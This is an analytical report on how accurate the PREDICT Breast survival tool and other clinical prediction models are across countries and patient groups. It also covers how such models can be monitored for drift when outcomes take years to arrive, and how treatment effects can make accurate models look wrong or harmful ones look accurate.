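Vreven and colleagues divided 101,282 women into 36 subgroups by receptor status, age and stage, and concluded that version 3.1 generally did better than version 2.2. By their figures, version 3.1 was closer to observed survival in 21 subgroups, but the 15 in which version 2.2 was closer contain about 66,000 women, or 65 per cent of the cohort. These 15 include the most common kind of patient, a woman between 50 and 75 with an ER-positive, HER2-negative tumour. Version 3.1 overestimated ten-year survival for these patients by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on stage, while version 2.2 was within 2 points.

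Version 3.1 was much more accurate for many HER2-positive tumours, though large errors remained. Among women aged 50 to 75 with stage III, ER-negative, HER2-positive disease, it predicted that 44.6 per cent would survive ten years, but 64.6 per cent did. Vreven and colleagues argue that such errors matter less in practice because these patients almost always receive treatment whatever the prediction. That is a fair point about treatment decisions, but a woman who reads that she will probably die within ten years is still badly misinformed if she will probably live longer.

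In the American registries, version 3.0 predicted total deaths closely because its errors offset each other. It predicted over 30 per cent too many deaths among Asian women with ER-negative cancer and at least 20 per cent too few among Black women with ER-positive cancer. It also tended to overestimate deaths from breast cancer and underestimate deaths from other causes. A tool can therefore predict overall survival accurately and still overstate the benefit of treatment, because chemotherapy prevents only deaths from breast cancer. The Dutch registry does not record the cause of death, so the Dutch studies could not detect this kind of error.

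### Women of 70 and over

Wolbink and colleagues broke down the ten-year error by age and by the number of other illnesses a woman had (comorbidity). The O/E ratios below are calculated from their survival figures.

| Group | Predicted survival | Observed survival | Gap in points | O/E for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 70–74 | 74.8% | 67.1% | 7.7 | 1.31 |
| Age 75–79 | 60.3% | 47.0% | 13.3 | 1.34 |
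| Age 80–84 | 45.6% | 28.0% | 17.6 | 1.32 |
| Age 85 and over | 28.8% | 12.3% | 16.5 | 1.23 |
| No other illness | 63.9% | 61.8% | 2.1 | 1.06 |
| One | 60.6% | 48.8% | 11.8 | 1.30 |
| Two | 59.4% | 45.2% | 14.2 | 1.35 |
| Three | 57.8% | 34.2% | 23.6 | 1.56 |
| Four | 53.7% | 28.8% | 24.9 | 1.54 |
| Five or more | 54.2% | 12.7% | 41.5 | 1.91 |

The gap in points widens with age up to 84, but the ratio hardly changes. The tool underestimated deaths by about a quarter at every age from 70 to 84, and the gap grew mainly because older women die more often. Both the gap and the ratio rise steeply with comorbidity. This supports Wolbink and colleagues' explanation that the tool underestimates deaths from other causes because it leaves out other illnesses. Records of those illnesses were missing for half the cohort, although survival in that half was similar.

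Adding comorbidity to the model would probably not be enough, though. The developers would also need to raise its average risk of death from other causes, which seems too low for older Dutch women. A model that leaves out other illnesses should still be right on average, underestimating survival for healthy women and overestimating it for ill ones. This one was about right for the healthiest women and overestimated survival for everyone else.

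Underestimating other causes of death inflates the predicted benefit of treatment. Suppose a woman's ten-year risk of dying of breast cancer would be 20 per cent if nothing else could kill her, and that chemotherapy cuts the death rate by a quarter. Her risk would then fall by 4.6 points, to 15.4 per cent. If the tool puts her risk of dying of something else at 30 per cent, the predicted benefit is 4.6 × 0.7, or 3.2 points. If that other risk is really 50 per cent, the benefit is only 2.3 points. Under the Cambridge thresholds, clinicians would discuss chemotherapy with her at 3.2 points but advise against it at 2.3. Only 2.1 per cent of the Dutch women had chemotherapy, so the error probably affects decisions about hormone therapy more often in this age group.

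Earlier versions did better with older patients. In the comparison by Vreven and colleagues, version 2.2 was more accurate than version 3.1 in 11 of the 12 subgroups of women over 75. Across all these women, version 2.2 overestimated ten-year survival by an average of about 6 points, and version 3.1 by about 10. Wolbink and colleagues also cite a good result for version 2.0, an O/E ratio of 1.12 at ten years, but their source was published in 2016, before version 2.0 existed, so it must have tested an earlier version.

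In an April 2026 study, Verheul and colleagues found a smaller error in the Netherlands. The intercept for women over 70 was 0.23, so a predicted ten-year risk of 40 per cent would mean a true risk of about 46 or 47 per cent. That error of 6 or 7 percentage points compares with 12.1 in the study by Wolbink and colleagues. In Sweden there was almost no error at this age.

Differences in study design explain only part of this. Verheul and colleagues excluded women over 85, but dropping everyone aged 85 and over from the other study would reduce its average error only to about 11.5 points. Assuming that 15 per cent of women smoked would reduce it by roughly another 0.6 points. Verheul and colleagues also included women diagnosed up to 2022, while the other cohort ended in 2009. If survival had improved since then, the predictions would fit the newer patients better, but Wolbink and colleagues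 cite evidence that survival has changed little for older Dutch women.

The rest of the difference may lie in how the teams ran the model. Both used the same registry and entered every woman as a non-smoker. Vreven and colleagues got an average predicted ten-year survival from version 3.1 of about 44 per cent for women aged 76 to 85, while Wolbink and colleagues got about 53 per cent for women aged 75 to 84. Observed survival differed much less, at 34 and 38 per cent, and the one-year difference in age could account for most of that gap. The public code that Wolbink and colleagues cite is in a repository named after version 3.0, although their check against the website should have revealed a wrong version. Running both teams' scripts on the same few hundred records would take an afternoon and show whether they ran the model differently. Both teams found that version 3.1 overestimates survival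 for older Dutch women, but the size of the overestimate remains uncertain.

### Women of 40 and under

In young women the error goes the other way. Verheul and colleagues found that version 3.1 overestimated mortality in women aged 40 and under, with an intercept of −0.21 and a slope of 0.79 in the Netherlands, and −0.08 and 0.85 in Sweden. Their abstract wrongly omits both minus signs, which appear in the results section along with a statement that mortality was overestimated. Vreven and colleagues' abstract has the same mistake, giving version 2.2's intercept as 0.07 instead of the −0.07 in the text. Anyone collecting validation results from abstracts alone would record these prediction errors in the wrong direction.

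The low slopes reflect predictions that are too spread out. Lundgren and colleagues compared versions 2.2 and 3.0 in the same Swedish database. Both versions were accurate for women with a predicted risk of up to about 20 per cent, but overestimated risk above that level. At ten years, version 2.2 overestimated the mortality of some high-risk women by 30 to 40 percentage points. Version 3.0 roughly halved the average error, from 9.8 to 5.1 points. The ten-year analysis included only 726 women and 106 deaths, which is close to the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, and the results for smaller groups within it are even less certain.

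Such errors may leave the recommendation unchanged but still mislead the patient. If a young woman has a predicted risk of 50 per cent but a true risk of 25 per cent, and we again assume that chemotherapy cuts the death rate by a quarter, the tool would show a benefit of about 9.5 points when the real one is 5.6. The Cambridge guideline recommends chemotherapy in both cases. But she may also be weighing the treatment's effect on her fertility, and might choose differently if she knew the real benefit.

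In the Alberta study, a good average concealed this problem. Version 2.1 predicted that 27.6 per cent of the women would die within ten years, and 27.4 per cent did. But the slope was only 0.56, because predictions above 50 per cent were far too high. The randomly assigned tumour sizes probably explain part of this, since random errors in an input spread the predictions out without making them more informative.

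The AUC also depends on the age range of the patients. When Verheul and colleagues calculated it within separate age groups, it fell from 0.75 to between 0.60 and 0.69. Much of the tool's ability to rank patients comes from older women dying sooner, which doctors already know. The lower range is the relevant one for a doctor deciding which of two 55-year-olds should have chemotherapy.

### Why no model is simply "validated"

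Researchers and guideline writers often describe a tool as validated. Van Calster and colleagues reject the term because patients differ between places, measurements differ, and both change over time. One of their examples is a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Across 24 groups of patients, its average ratio of observed to predicted deaths (the O/E ratio) was 0.65, but the expected range for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that knew only the average could not have told whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or about half as many.

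Differences in measurement affect PREDICT too. Lundgren and colleagues report that Swedish laboratories classed a tumour as ER-positive if at least 10 per cent of its cells carried the oestrogen receptor, while Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 1 per cent. A woman whose tumour had the receptor in 5 per cent of its cells would be classed as ER-negative in Stockholm and ER-positive in Wenzhou, and she would get a different prediction in each city because PREDICT uses a separate model for each type.

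In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. Their main example is a model sold by the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then decided to adapt the next version to each site.

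The comparison with PREDICT is only partly fair. Youssef and colleagues are most concerned about models that depend on how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order and when. PREDICT relies mainly on the tumour and the patient's age, which may be why its AUC has held up across continents. A hospital that treats 200 women a year, of whom perhaps 20 die within five years, would need to include patients from at least five years and follow them for another five to record even 100 deaths. Testing a tool like this by country or region is therefore more realistic than testing it by hospital. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring but would never guarantee good results in the next place.

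### One model for everyone or a version for each country

If the tool is accurate in Sweden but not in Japan, its operators can keep one model and publish warnings, or adjust the model for each country. A single model is easier to maintain and correct, and it can use data from far more patients than most countries could supply.

Basmadjian and colleagues built two local models from Alberta's data on women under 40, one using a form of Cox regression that drops weak predictors and the other a machine-learning method called a random survival forest. Both did worse than PREDICT, underestimating ten-year mortality by 11 and 16 percentage points. This may be weaker evidence for a global model than it appears, because a model should at least reproduce the average death rate of the patients it was built on. The observed rate may be too high, since it includes only women with complete outcomes, which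 means women who died within ten years and survivors who were followed for the full ten. If so, the new models were better than they appeared, and PREDICT's close match at ten years was partly luck.

A model built for one population may also perform less well in another. *Development of a prediction model for breast cancer* describes a model based on Taiwan's national registry. Its developers tested it on American patients and found that it ranked women of all races well but was poorly calibrated for white and Black women. They suggested PREDICT for patients who were not Asian.

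The argument for local versions is based on the size of the errors. A doctor who reads a warning that survival is "overestimated in older women" still doesn't know what number to give the patient. One compromise is to keep the same hazard ratios everywhere and change only the baseline hazard. Lundgren and colleagues favour this approach because the tool already ranks patients well.

Among women with ER-negative disease at the Japanese hospital, version 3.0 predicted that 22.7 per cent would die within ten years, but only 10.6 per cent did. Multiplying the predicted death rate by 0.44 would correct this and lower a predicted risk of 30 per cent to about 14 per cent. But only 36 women in this group died, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.60, and the corrected risk anywhere from 11 to 19 per cent. The corrected figure is probably more accurate for patients at that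 hospital, but it is too uncertain to use throughout Japan.

Changing the baseline hazard moves every prediction in the same direction, so it would not correct the tool's errors for the young Swedish women, whose low predictions were right but whose high ones were too high. Lowering them all would make the low ones wrong, so the developers would have to narrow the spread of predictions instead. Having one version per country also would not account for differences within a country, such as those between Black and Asian women in the United States. The developers could give each ethnic group its own baseline, but if Black women die more often because they receive worse care, the tool would then present the effects of that care as a characteristic of the patient.

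The present evidence justifies a national baseline where a large registry shows a consistent error and records the cause of death, so that developers know which of the two death rates to change. Elsewhere, the shared model with a specific warning is safer. The warning should give the size and direction of the error.

### Where nobody has tested the tool

Published tests come mostly from Europe, North America and East and South-East Asia. South America is represented by a Brazilian study, *Validation of the online PREDICT tool*, which found that PREDICT had excellent calibration in women with ER-positive tumours who took hormone therapy, but overestimated survival and chemotherapy benefit in ER-negative disease. The long lists of earlier tests in recent studies include none from Africa, the Middle East or Australia, although the site has many Australian visitors.

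Australia has good cancer registries, so researchers could run that test there now. Much of sub-Saharan Africa has no registry that covers the whole population and follows patients for ten years. Women there often reach a hospital later, and some cannot get or finish the treatment the prediction is based on, so the tool may well overestimate their survival. A group of hospitals could still save each woman's form entries at the time of surgery and trace her five years later by telephone or through her family. Where a quarter of patients die within five years, the hospitals would need to follow 400 women to record the first 100 deaths.

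## Monitoring performance when outcomes take years to arrive

A validation shows how accurate a tool was for past patients. As patients, treatments and laboratory methods change, an unchanged model can become less accurate, which statisticians call drift. Monitoring means repeatedly comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as people use the tool.

PREDICT Breast's survival estimates take years to compare with actual outcomes. If a doctor tells a woman in 2026 that 85 in 100 women like her will be alive in ten years, nobody can fully check that figure until 2036, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the version that produced it. The website is open to anyone and stores no identities, so its operators never learn what happened to the women whose details doctors entered.

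People monitoring a cancer prediction tool have to rely on cancer registries, as in an external validation. This tests the predictions on women similar to those doctors treat, but it doesn't check what doctors type into the form. If some doctors enter a tumour's size in centimetres instead of millimetres, their patients will get wrong predictions and the registry results won't reveal the error.

Complaints and incident reports can't fill this gap. A woman who dies within ten years despite a predicted ten-year survival of 90 per cent may be one of the ten in a hundred whose deaths the tool predicted, so a single death can't show that the probability was wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the incident reports on AI devices held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many entries were missing or vague, and the reports did not cover the most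 serious risks, such as a model built on data from unrepresentative patients.

### What operators can watch while they wait

Some evidence is available long before the ten-year results, although it answers narrower questions.

| Delay | What operators can watch | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Values entered, missing fields, average predicted risk | Software faults, changes in measurement, new kinds of patient | Whether predictions are right |
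| 1–2 years | Early deaths in a registry | Large errors, mainly in aggressive cancers and other causes of death | Errors about later deaths |
| 5 years | Five-year survival | Smaller errors, and errors in large subgroups | Errors about late relapses |
| 10 years | Ten-year survival | Whether the figure most doctors use was right | Whether it is right for today's patients |

The operators could keep daily counts of ages, tumour sizes, "unknown" entries and predicted risks for each country without recording patients' identities. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a working example at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The model estimates which inpatients need palliative care, using 126 inputs and running about 80,000 times a day.

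Four team members take turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which usually takes five to ten minutes. The dashboard compares the last two weeks of risk scores and inputs with the data used to build the model. It also tracks missing values and how often the model runs, because a day with no runs probably means a data feed has failed.

Most of the faults the team found were technical, such as a database that was unavailable overnight. One affected the patients' data directly. The number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, appeared to be falling gradually because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that the model's software did not recognise. The team found and fixed this fault without any outcome data.

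On PREDICT's site, a sudden run of tumour sizes entered as 2 millimetres from one country might mean that users there are entering sizes in centimetres. A jump in "unknown" entries for HER2 might mean that a change to the web page has broken that field.

These counts don't measure whether the predictions are still accurate. If a new drug halved deaths from breast cancer, the predictions would become far too pessimistic, but the dashboard wouldn't change because doctors would enter the same ages and tumour sizes as before. The dashboard can also change when accuracy hasn't. If more doctors use the tool for older women, the average predicted risk will rise without any individual prediction becoming less accurate. That shift would still matter for PREDICT, because version 3.1 overestimates survival in older Dutch women and more patients would then receive predictions with that error.

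*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a "canary" while waiting for the one the model predicts. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, a hospital could track how well it predicts survival at 5 days. The earlier outcome does not have to meet the standards for a substitute outcome in a clinical trial, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

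PREDICT's baseline hazard builds up over time, so the developers can fairly easily calculate each woman's two-year risk by adding it up only to two years, even though the website doesn't display that figure. But few women with early breast cancer die within two years. ER-negative cancers tend to return within the first five years, while ER-positive ones can return after ten or more, so early deaths provide little information about ER-positive tumours, the most common type.

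Five-year results can also be falsely reassuring. For the young Swedish women described earlier, version 3.0 had an average error of 0.7 percentage points at five years but 5.1 points at ten.

### How many deaths a check needs

Suppose the tool is too optimistic, with a true O/E ratio of 1.2. This error can change the advice a woman gets. If her predicted ten-year risk is 12 per cent, her true risk is 14.4 per cent. With the same assumed effect of chemotherapy as before, her benefit is 3.4 percentage points rather than the 2.9 the tool shows, which puts her above the Cambridge threshold for discussing treatment.

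To find out how many deaths are needed to detect this error, statisticians work with the logarithm of the O/E ratio. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is about 1/√D, where D is the number of deaths. They usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real error (80 per cent power). The logarithm must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

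ln 1.2 = 2.8 / √D, so D = (2.8 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 236

If 10 per cent of patients die within five years, 236 deaths require about 2,400 patients. The number rises quickly for smaller errors.

| True O/E ratio | Deaths needed | Patients needed at 10% five-year mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 863 | about 8,600 |
| 1.2 | 236 | about 2,400 |
| 1.3 | 114 | about 1,100 |
| 1.5 | 48 | about 480 |

A country of two million people would have roughly 1,600 new breast cancers a year at the British rate of diagnosis. If PREDICT is suitable for 1,200 of those women, it takes two years to collect 2,400 patients and another five to follow the last of them, so the evaluation takes seven years. A country of 400,000 people, with 240 suitable patients a year, would need 15 years.

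Researchers can get an answer sooner if a registry already holds older records. They count this year's deaths among all women who had surgery in the past five years and compare them with the number the tool predicts for this year, instead of following one group from surgery. The larger country would have about 120 such deaths a year and would reach 236 in two years. The smaller one would still need about ten years, so it would do better to pool its records with those of similar countries.

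This shortcut mixes patients from different years. Women who die in the fifth year after surgery had their operations five years ago, and their treatment may already be out of date. No statistical method can show how today's patients will fare in their fifth year.

Small subgroups are much harder to monitor. If women aged 40 and under make up 5 per cent of patients and have the same 10 per cent mortality, a country would need about 47,000 patients of all ages to detect an O/E ratio of 1.2 in this subgroup. The country of two million would take almost 40 years to collect that many.

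### Methods for detecting a change

Monitoring only the AUC can miss worsening calibration, because the AUC does not measure it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened.

In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of heart disease risk that had almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the other. A monitoring team should therefore track calibration first.

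The simplest method is to repeat the O/E calculation every year. The team adds up the predicted chance of dying that year for every woman alive at the start of it, which gives the expected number of deaths. In the country of two million, the tool might predict 120 deaths when 144 occur. The ratio is then 1.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.41, so the tool is probably too optimistic, but the size of the error is uncertain.

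Testing a tool's performance every year raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team tests the accumulated data on deaths once a year for five years, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent.

**Cumulative-sum charts.** A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up small deviations over time. Factories developed such charts to notice when a machine was going out of adjustment. To watch for an O/E ratio of 1.2, the team updates a running total every quarter, where O is the number of observed deaths and E the number expected:

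new total = old total + O × ln 1.2 − 0.2 × E

In this invented example, the tool predicts 30 deaths each quarter, and the alarm threshold is 3. The total rises only when deaths exceed the prediction by about 10 per cent or more. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero so that past good performance cannot hide a current problem.

| Quarter | Observed deaths | Change | Running total |
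|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 3 | 37 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 35 | +0.38 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 39 | +1.11 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 33 | +0.02 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 38 | +0.93 | 3.18 (alarm) |

None of these quarters is unusual by itself, since chance alone would often produce from about 19 to 41 deaths in a quarter. But from the third quarter on, 182 women died, compared with the 150 the tool predicted.

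Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With a threshold of 3 and 30 expected deaths a quarter, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 35 years and an average wait of about six quarters to detect a true ratio of 1.2.

In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a chart detected a change in a blood-pressure model after only five more patients. The simulated change was large, and the model predicted blood pressure 15 minutes ahead, so each outcome was known almost at once.

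**Dynamic calibration curves.** Observed-to-expected (O/E) checks and CUSUM charts can show that a tool predicts too many or too few deaths overall, but not which predictions are wrong. A calibration curve shows at which levels of risk the predictions are wrong by plotting the observed death rate at each level of predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues suggest that a precise curve needs at least 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not.

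A dynamic curve is updated by software after each new outcome, with recent patients given more weight. For each patient, the software measures the distance between the patient's predicted risk and the current curve, and stores it in a "window" of recent patients. It then tries every possible split of the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the average distance in the two parts. If any difference is larger than chance would explain, the software raises an alarm and drops the older part.

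The window grows automatically while nothing changes, which makes the comparison more sensitive. After a change, it shrinks to include mostly patients from the new period, and the developers can use their records to correct the model.

When monitoring five-year survival predictions, the team must wait until five years after each woman's surgery to add her to the data, even if she died sooner. If a woman dies in her second year, her five-year outcome is known immediately, but a survivor's is not known until the five years are up. If the software added deaths as they happened, the newest part of the window would contain only women who had died, and the tool would appear to greatly overestimate survival. Waiting means that the curve always lags by five years.

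**Tests that need few outcomes.** Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose two separate tests. One compares the data from before and after release to see whether they differ. The other checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, which doctors choose in advance:

performance before − performance now > τ

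The tolerance for error matters because in a very large registry even a trivial difference is statistically significant. A team monitoring PREDICT could set it at the smallest error that would move a typical patient across a treatment threshold.

Dolin and colleagues also discuss ways to manage with fewer known outcomes. In active labelling, the team follows up only the patients whose outcomes would be most informative. A team could also use a substitute outcome that is available earlier, although its link to the real outcome may change over time. They argue for this approach and list many unsolved problems, but do not try it on a working tool.

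Active labelling helps when outcomes exist but are expensive to collect. For example, the Dutch registry does not record causes of death, so researchers could look up the cause for a few hundred well-chosen women instead of many thousands. Hospitals that trace patients by telephone could save money in the same way. But active labelling cannot help with deaths that have not happened yet, which is PREDICT's main difficulty.

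### False alarms across countries and subgroups

A tool used worldwide needs many checks, and each one can give a false alarm. Take the 36 subgroups into which Vreven and colleagues divided their Dutch patients. If the tool is accurate in all of them and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

If ten countries each run those 36 checks once a year, they should expect about 18 false alarms in total each year. Investigating each one takes time, and a small academic team that repeatedly finds nothing wrong may stop taking alarms seriously.

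A stricter standard for each check reduces false alarms but requires data on more deaths. To keep the chance of any false alarm across all 360 checks at 5 per cent, each check would need about 650 deaths instead of 236 to detect an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.2. At 10 per cent mortality, each country would need about 6,500 patients in every subgroup, which hardly any country could supply.

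Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. A team that sets this rate at 10 per cent accepts that about one in ten alarms will be false, but it can detect more real errors than if it tried to prevent every false alarm.

Running fewer checks is probably better for a tool like PREDICT. Earlier validations have shown where the model is weak, so each country could choose four checks in advance, such as all patients, women over 70, women aged 40 and under, and ER-negative disease. Each check would need data on about 335 deaths. Each country's team could still look at other subgroups, but would treat a surprising result as something to test on another country's data.

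### A tool whose outcomes arrive within days

Monitoring is much faster for tools that predict events in hospital. One of the most widely used is the Epic sepsis model, discussed earlier as an example of a model that needed local testing. Epic released the first version in 2018.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted that version before outsiders published a large test of it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, where the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 for outside tests. A short wait for outcomes helps only if somebody compares them with the predictions. Here the outcomes were available within days, but this evidence took three years to appear.

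Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model, which is adapted to each site, in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version kept running in the background without alerting anyone, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84.

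The new version still produced many false alarms. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, even though both used the same product.

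By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first, so their patients did not benefit from any improvements in the second.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients for 24 weeks, but doctors did not see the scores. They therefore could not treat patients because of a prediction and so change the outcome, as happens with tools already in use.

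By one common definition, 5,832 of the hospital visits involved sepsis, or about 243 a week. The country of two million would take two years to record that many deaths. Dutta and colleagues could calculate the AUC for each week, and they found no drift. But they did not report weekly calibration, which can worsen while the AUC stays the same, as happened with the kidney injury models.

Outcomes that arrive quickly can also be harder to define. The same model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used. If a hospital switched definitions, the model's measured performance would change even though the model had not. Death takes longer to observe but is easier to define.

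A monitoring system needs a stored record of each prediction. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers saved every live prediction in three German hospitals, along with the data behind it, and then matched it with the patient's diagnosis at discharge. The average AUC was 0.942, almost the same as on past records, but it fell to 0.863 when they applied one hospital's models to another's patients. Most of the researchers worked for the company that made the software. A hospital that uses PREDICT could keep the same kind of record in its own files, which identify the patients, and look up their survival years later.

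### How much monitoring takes place

A review of the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023 found that 62 of the summaries (9.0 per cent) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite this review when they write that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for such surveillance, which is a broader claim than the review's finding.

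A company may monitor its product without mentioning it in the summary, so the share of devices with some monitoring could be higher. But a study described in a summary may never be completed. More than three quarters of the devices were for radiology, where software mostly interprets scans, so the figure is weak evidence of how often prognostic tools such as PREDICT are monitored.

Surveys of US hospitals give much higher numbers. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2024 national survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals that used predictive models in their electronic records, 82 per cent checked at least some of them for accuracy, 74 per cent checked for bias, and 79 per cent evaluated or monitored them after launch. Only 58 per cent evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch.

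Another 18 per cent said they did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, leaving only about 3 per cent who said it did not. The respondent was usually the head of information technology. If that person doesn't know, it seems unlikely that anyone would act on a warning quickly.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same surveys and found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. Those hospitals would not know whom to tell about an error.

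The share of hospitals that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models locally rose from 63 to 71 per cent over the same period, according to Chang and colleagues. But hospitals reported this themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. The survey also did not establish what the checks involved, so a hospital that checked its model once after launch could give the same answer as one that checked it every week.

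These figures also leave out websites such as PREDICT, which doctors open in a browser outside the record system. A hospital could truthfully report that it monitors all its models while its oncologists use PREDICT every day and nobody checks the results.

When experts can judge a decision immediately, reviewers can start by checking every case and check fewer as evidence builds up. For example, if an AI system prescribes acne treatments from a short list, a physician could approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

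Even if the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent.

PREDICT's operators cannot copy this staged approach directly, because an oncologist who reads a predicted survival of 85 per cent cannot tell whether it should have been 80. They could define the stages by the number of deaths instead of the number of patients. After releasing a new version, they might check early deaths every quarter until about 236 had occurred, and move to yearly checks only if the ratio of observed to expected deaths was close to 1.

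## Telling a failing model apart from the effects of treatment

Suppose a monitoring team finds that 81 women died for every 100 deaths a tool predicted. The tool may overestimate risk, or its predictions may have been right and doctors may have prevented the other 19 deaths by treating the women at highest risk. The developers should lower the predictions only in the first case. Methods for detecting drift can't distinguish these cases, because they only compare predictions with outcomes.

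### How good treatment makes an accurate tool look wrong

A hypothetical tool predicts a woman's risk of dying of breast cancer within ten years without chemotherapy. It predicts a risk of 5 per cent for 1,000 women and 30 per cent for another 1,000, and both figures are correct. Without chemotherapy, 350 of these women would die. Doctors give chemotherapy to the high-risk group, where it cuts the death rate by a quarter, as in the earlier examples. Deaths in that group fall from 300 to 235, and total deaths fall to 285.

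The O/E ratio is 285 ÷ 350, or 0.81, so the tool seems to overestimate risk. Its AUC also drops, from 0.72 to 0.69, because treatment has brought high-risk women's outcomes closer to low-risk women's. Both measures worsened even though the predictions helped doctors save 65 lives.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) suggests that effective treatment may explain part of the first Epic sepsis model's poor result at the University of Michigan. If staff prevented sepsis by treating some patients promptly after an alert, those correct alerts would have counted as false alarms.

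Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the same sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47 when researchers counted only those predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. The model's apparent skill had depended on information from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

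PREDICT Breast largely avoids this second problem because its inputs describe the patient and her tumour at the time of surgery. It also reduces the first because users enter the treatments, so researchers validating it can calculate each woman's expected risk with the treatment she received. In the example above, they would expect 235 deaths in the treated group rather than 300, and the O/E ratio would be 1.

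That adjustment works only if the treatment records are accurate. Verheul and colleagues assumed that every woman completed the treatment in her record, and they list adherence among the possible reasons the tool fitted Swedish patients better than Dutch ones. PREDICT assumes that hormone therapy cuts the breast cancer death rate by about 32 per cent. Among 1,000 women with an untreated risk of 20 per cent, PREDICT would predict 141 deaths with hormone therapy. If a third of the women stopped too early to benefit, about 160 would die. The O/E ratio would be 1.14, and PREDICT would appear to underestimate deaths even though its estimate of the untreated risk was correct.

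### How a harmful tool can look accurate

The opposite error occurs when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit.

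These invented numbers show the result for 100 patients of each kind:

| Tumour | Alive at six months when everyone had radiotherapy | Alive at six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm, even when the treatment helped on average. They cite scores for small cell lung cancer as a real case of the same reasoning, because doctors use them to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They do not show that those scores have harmed anyone.

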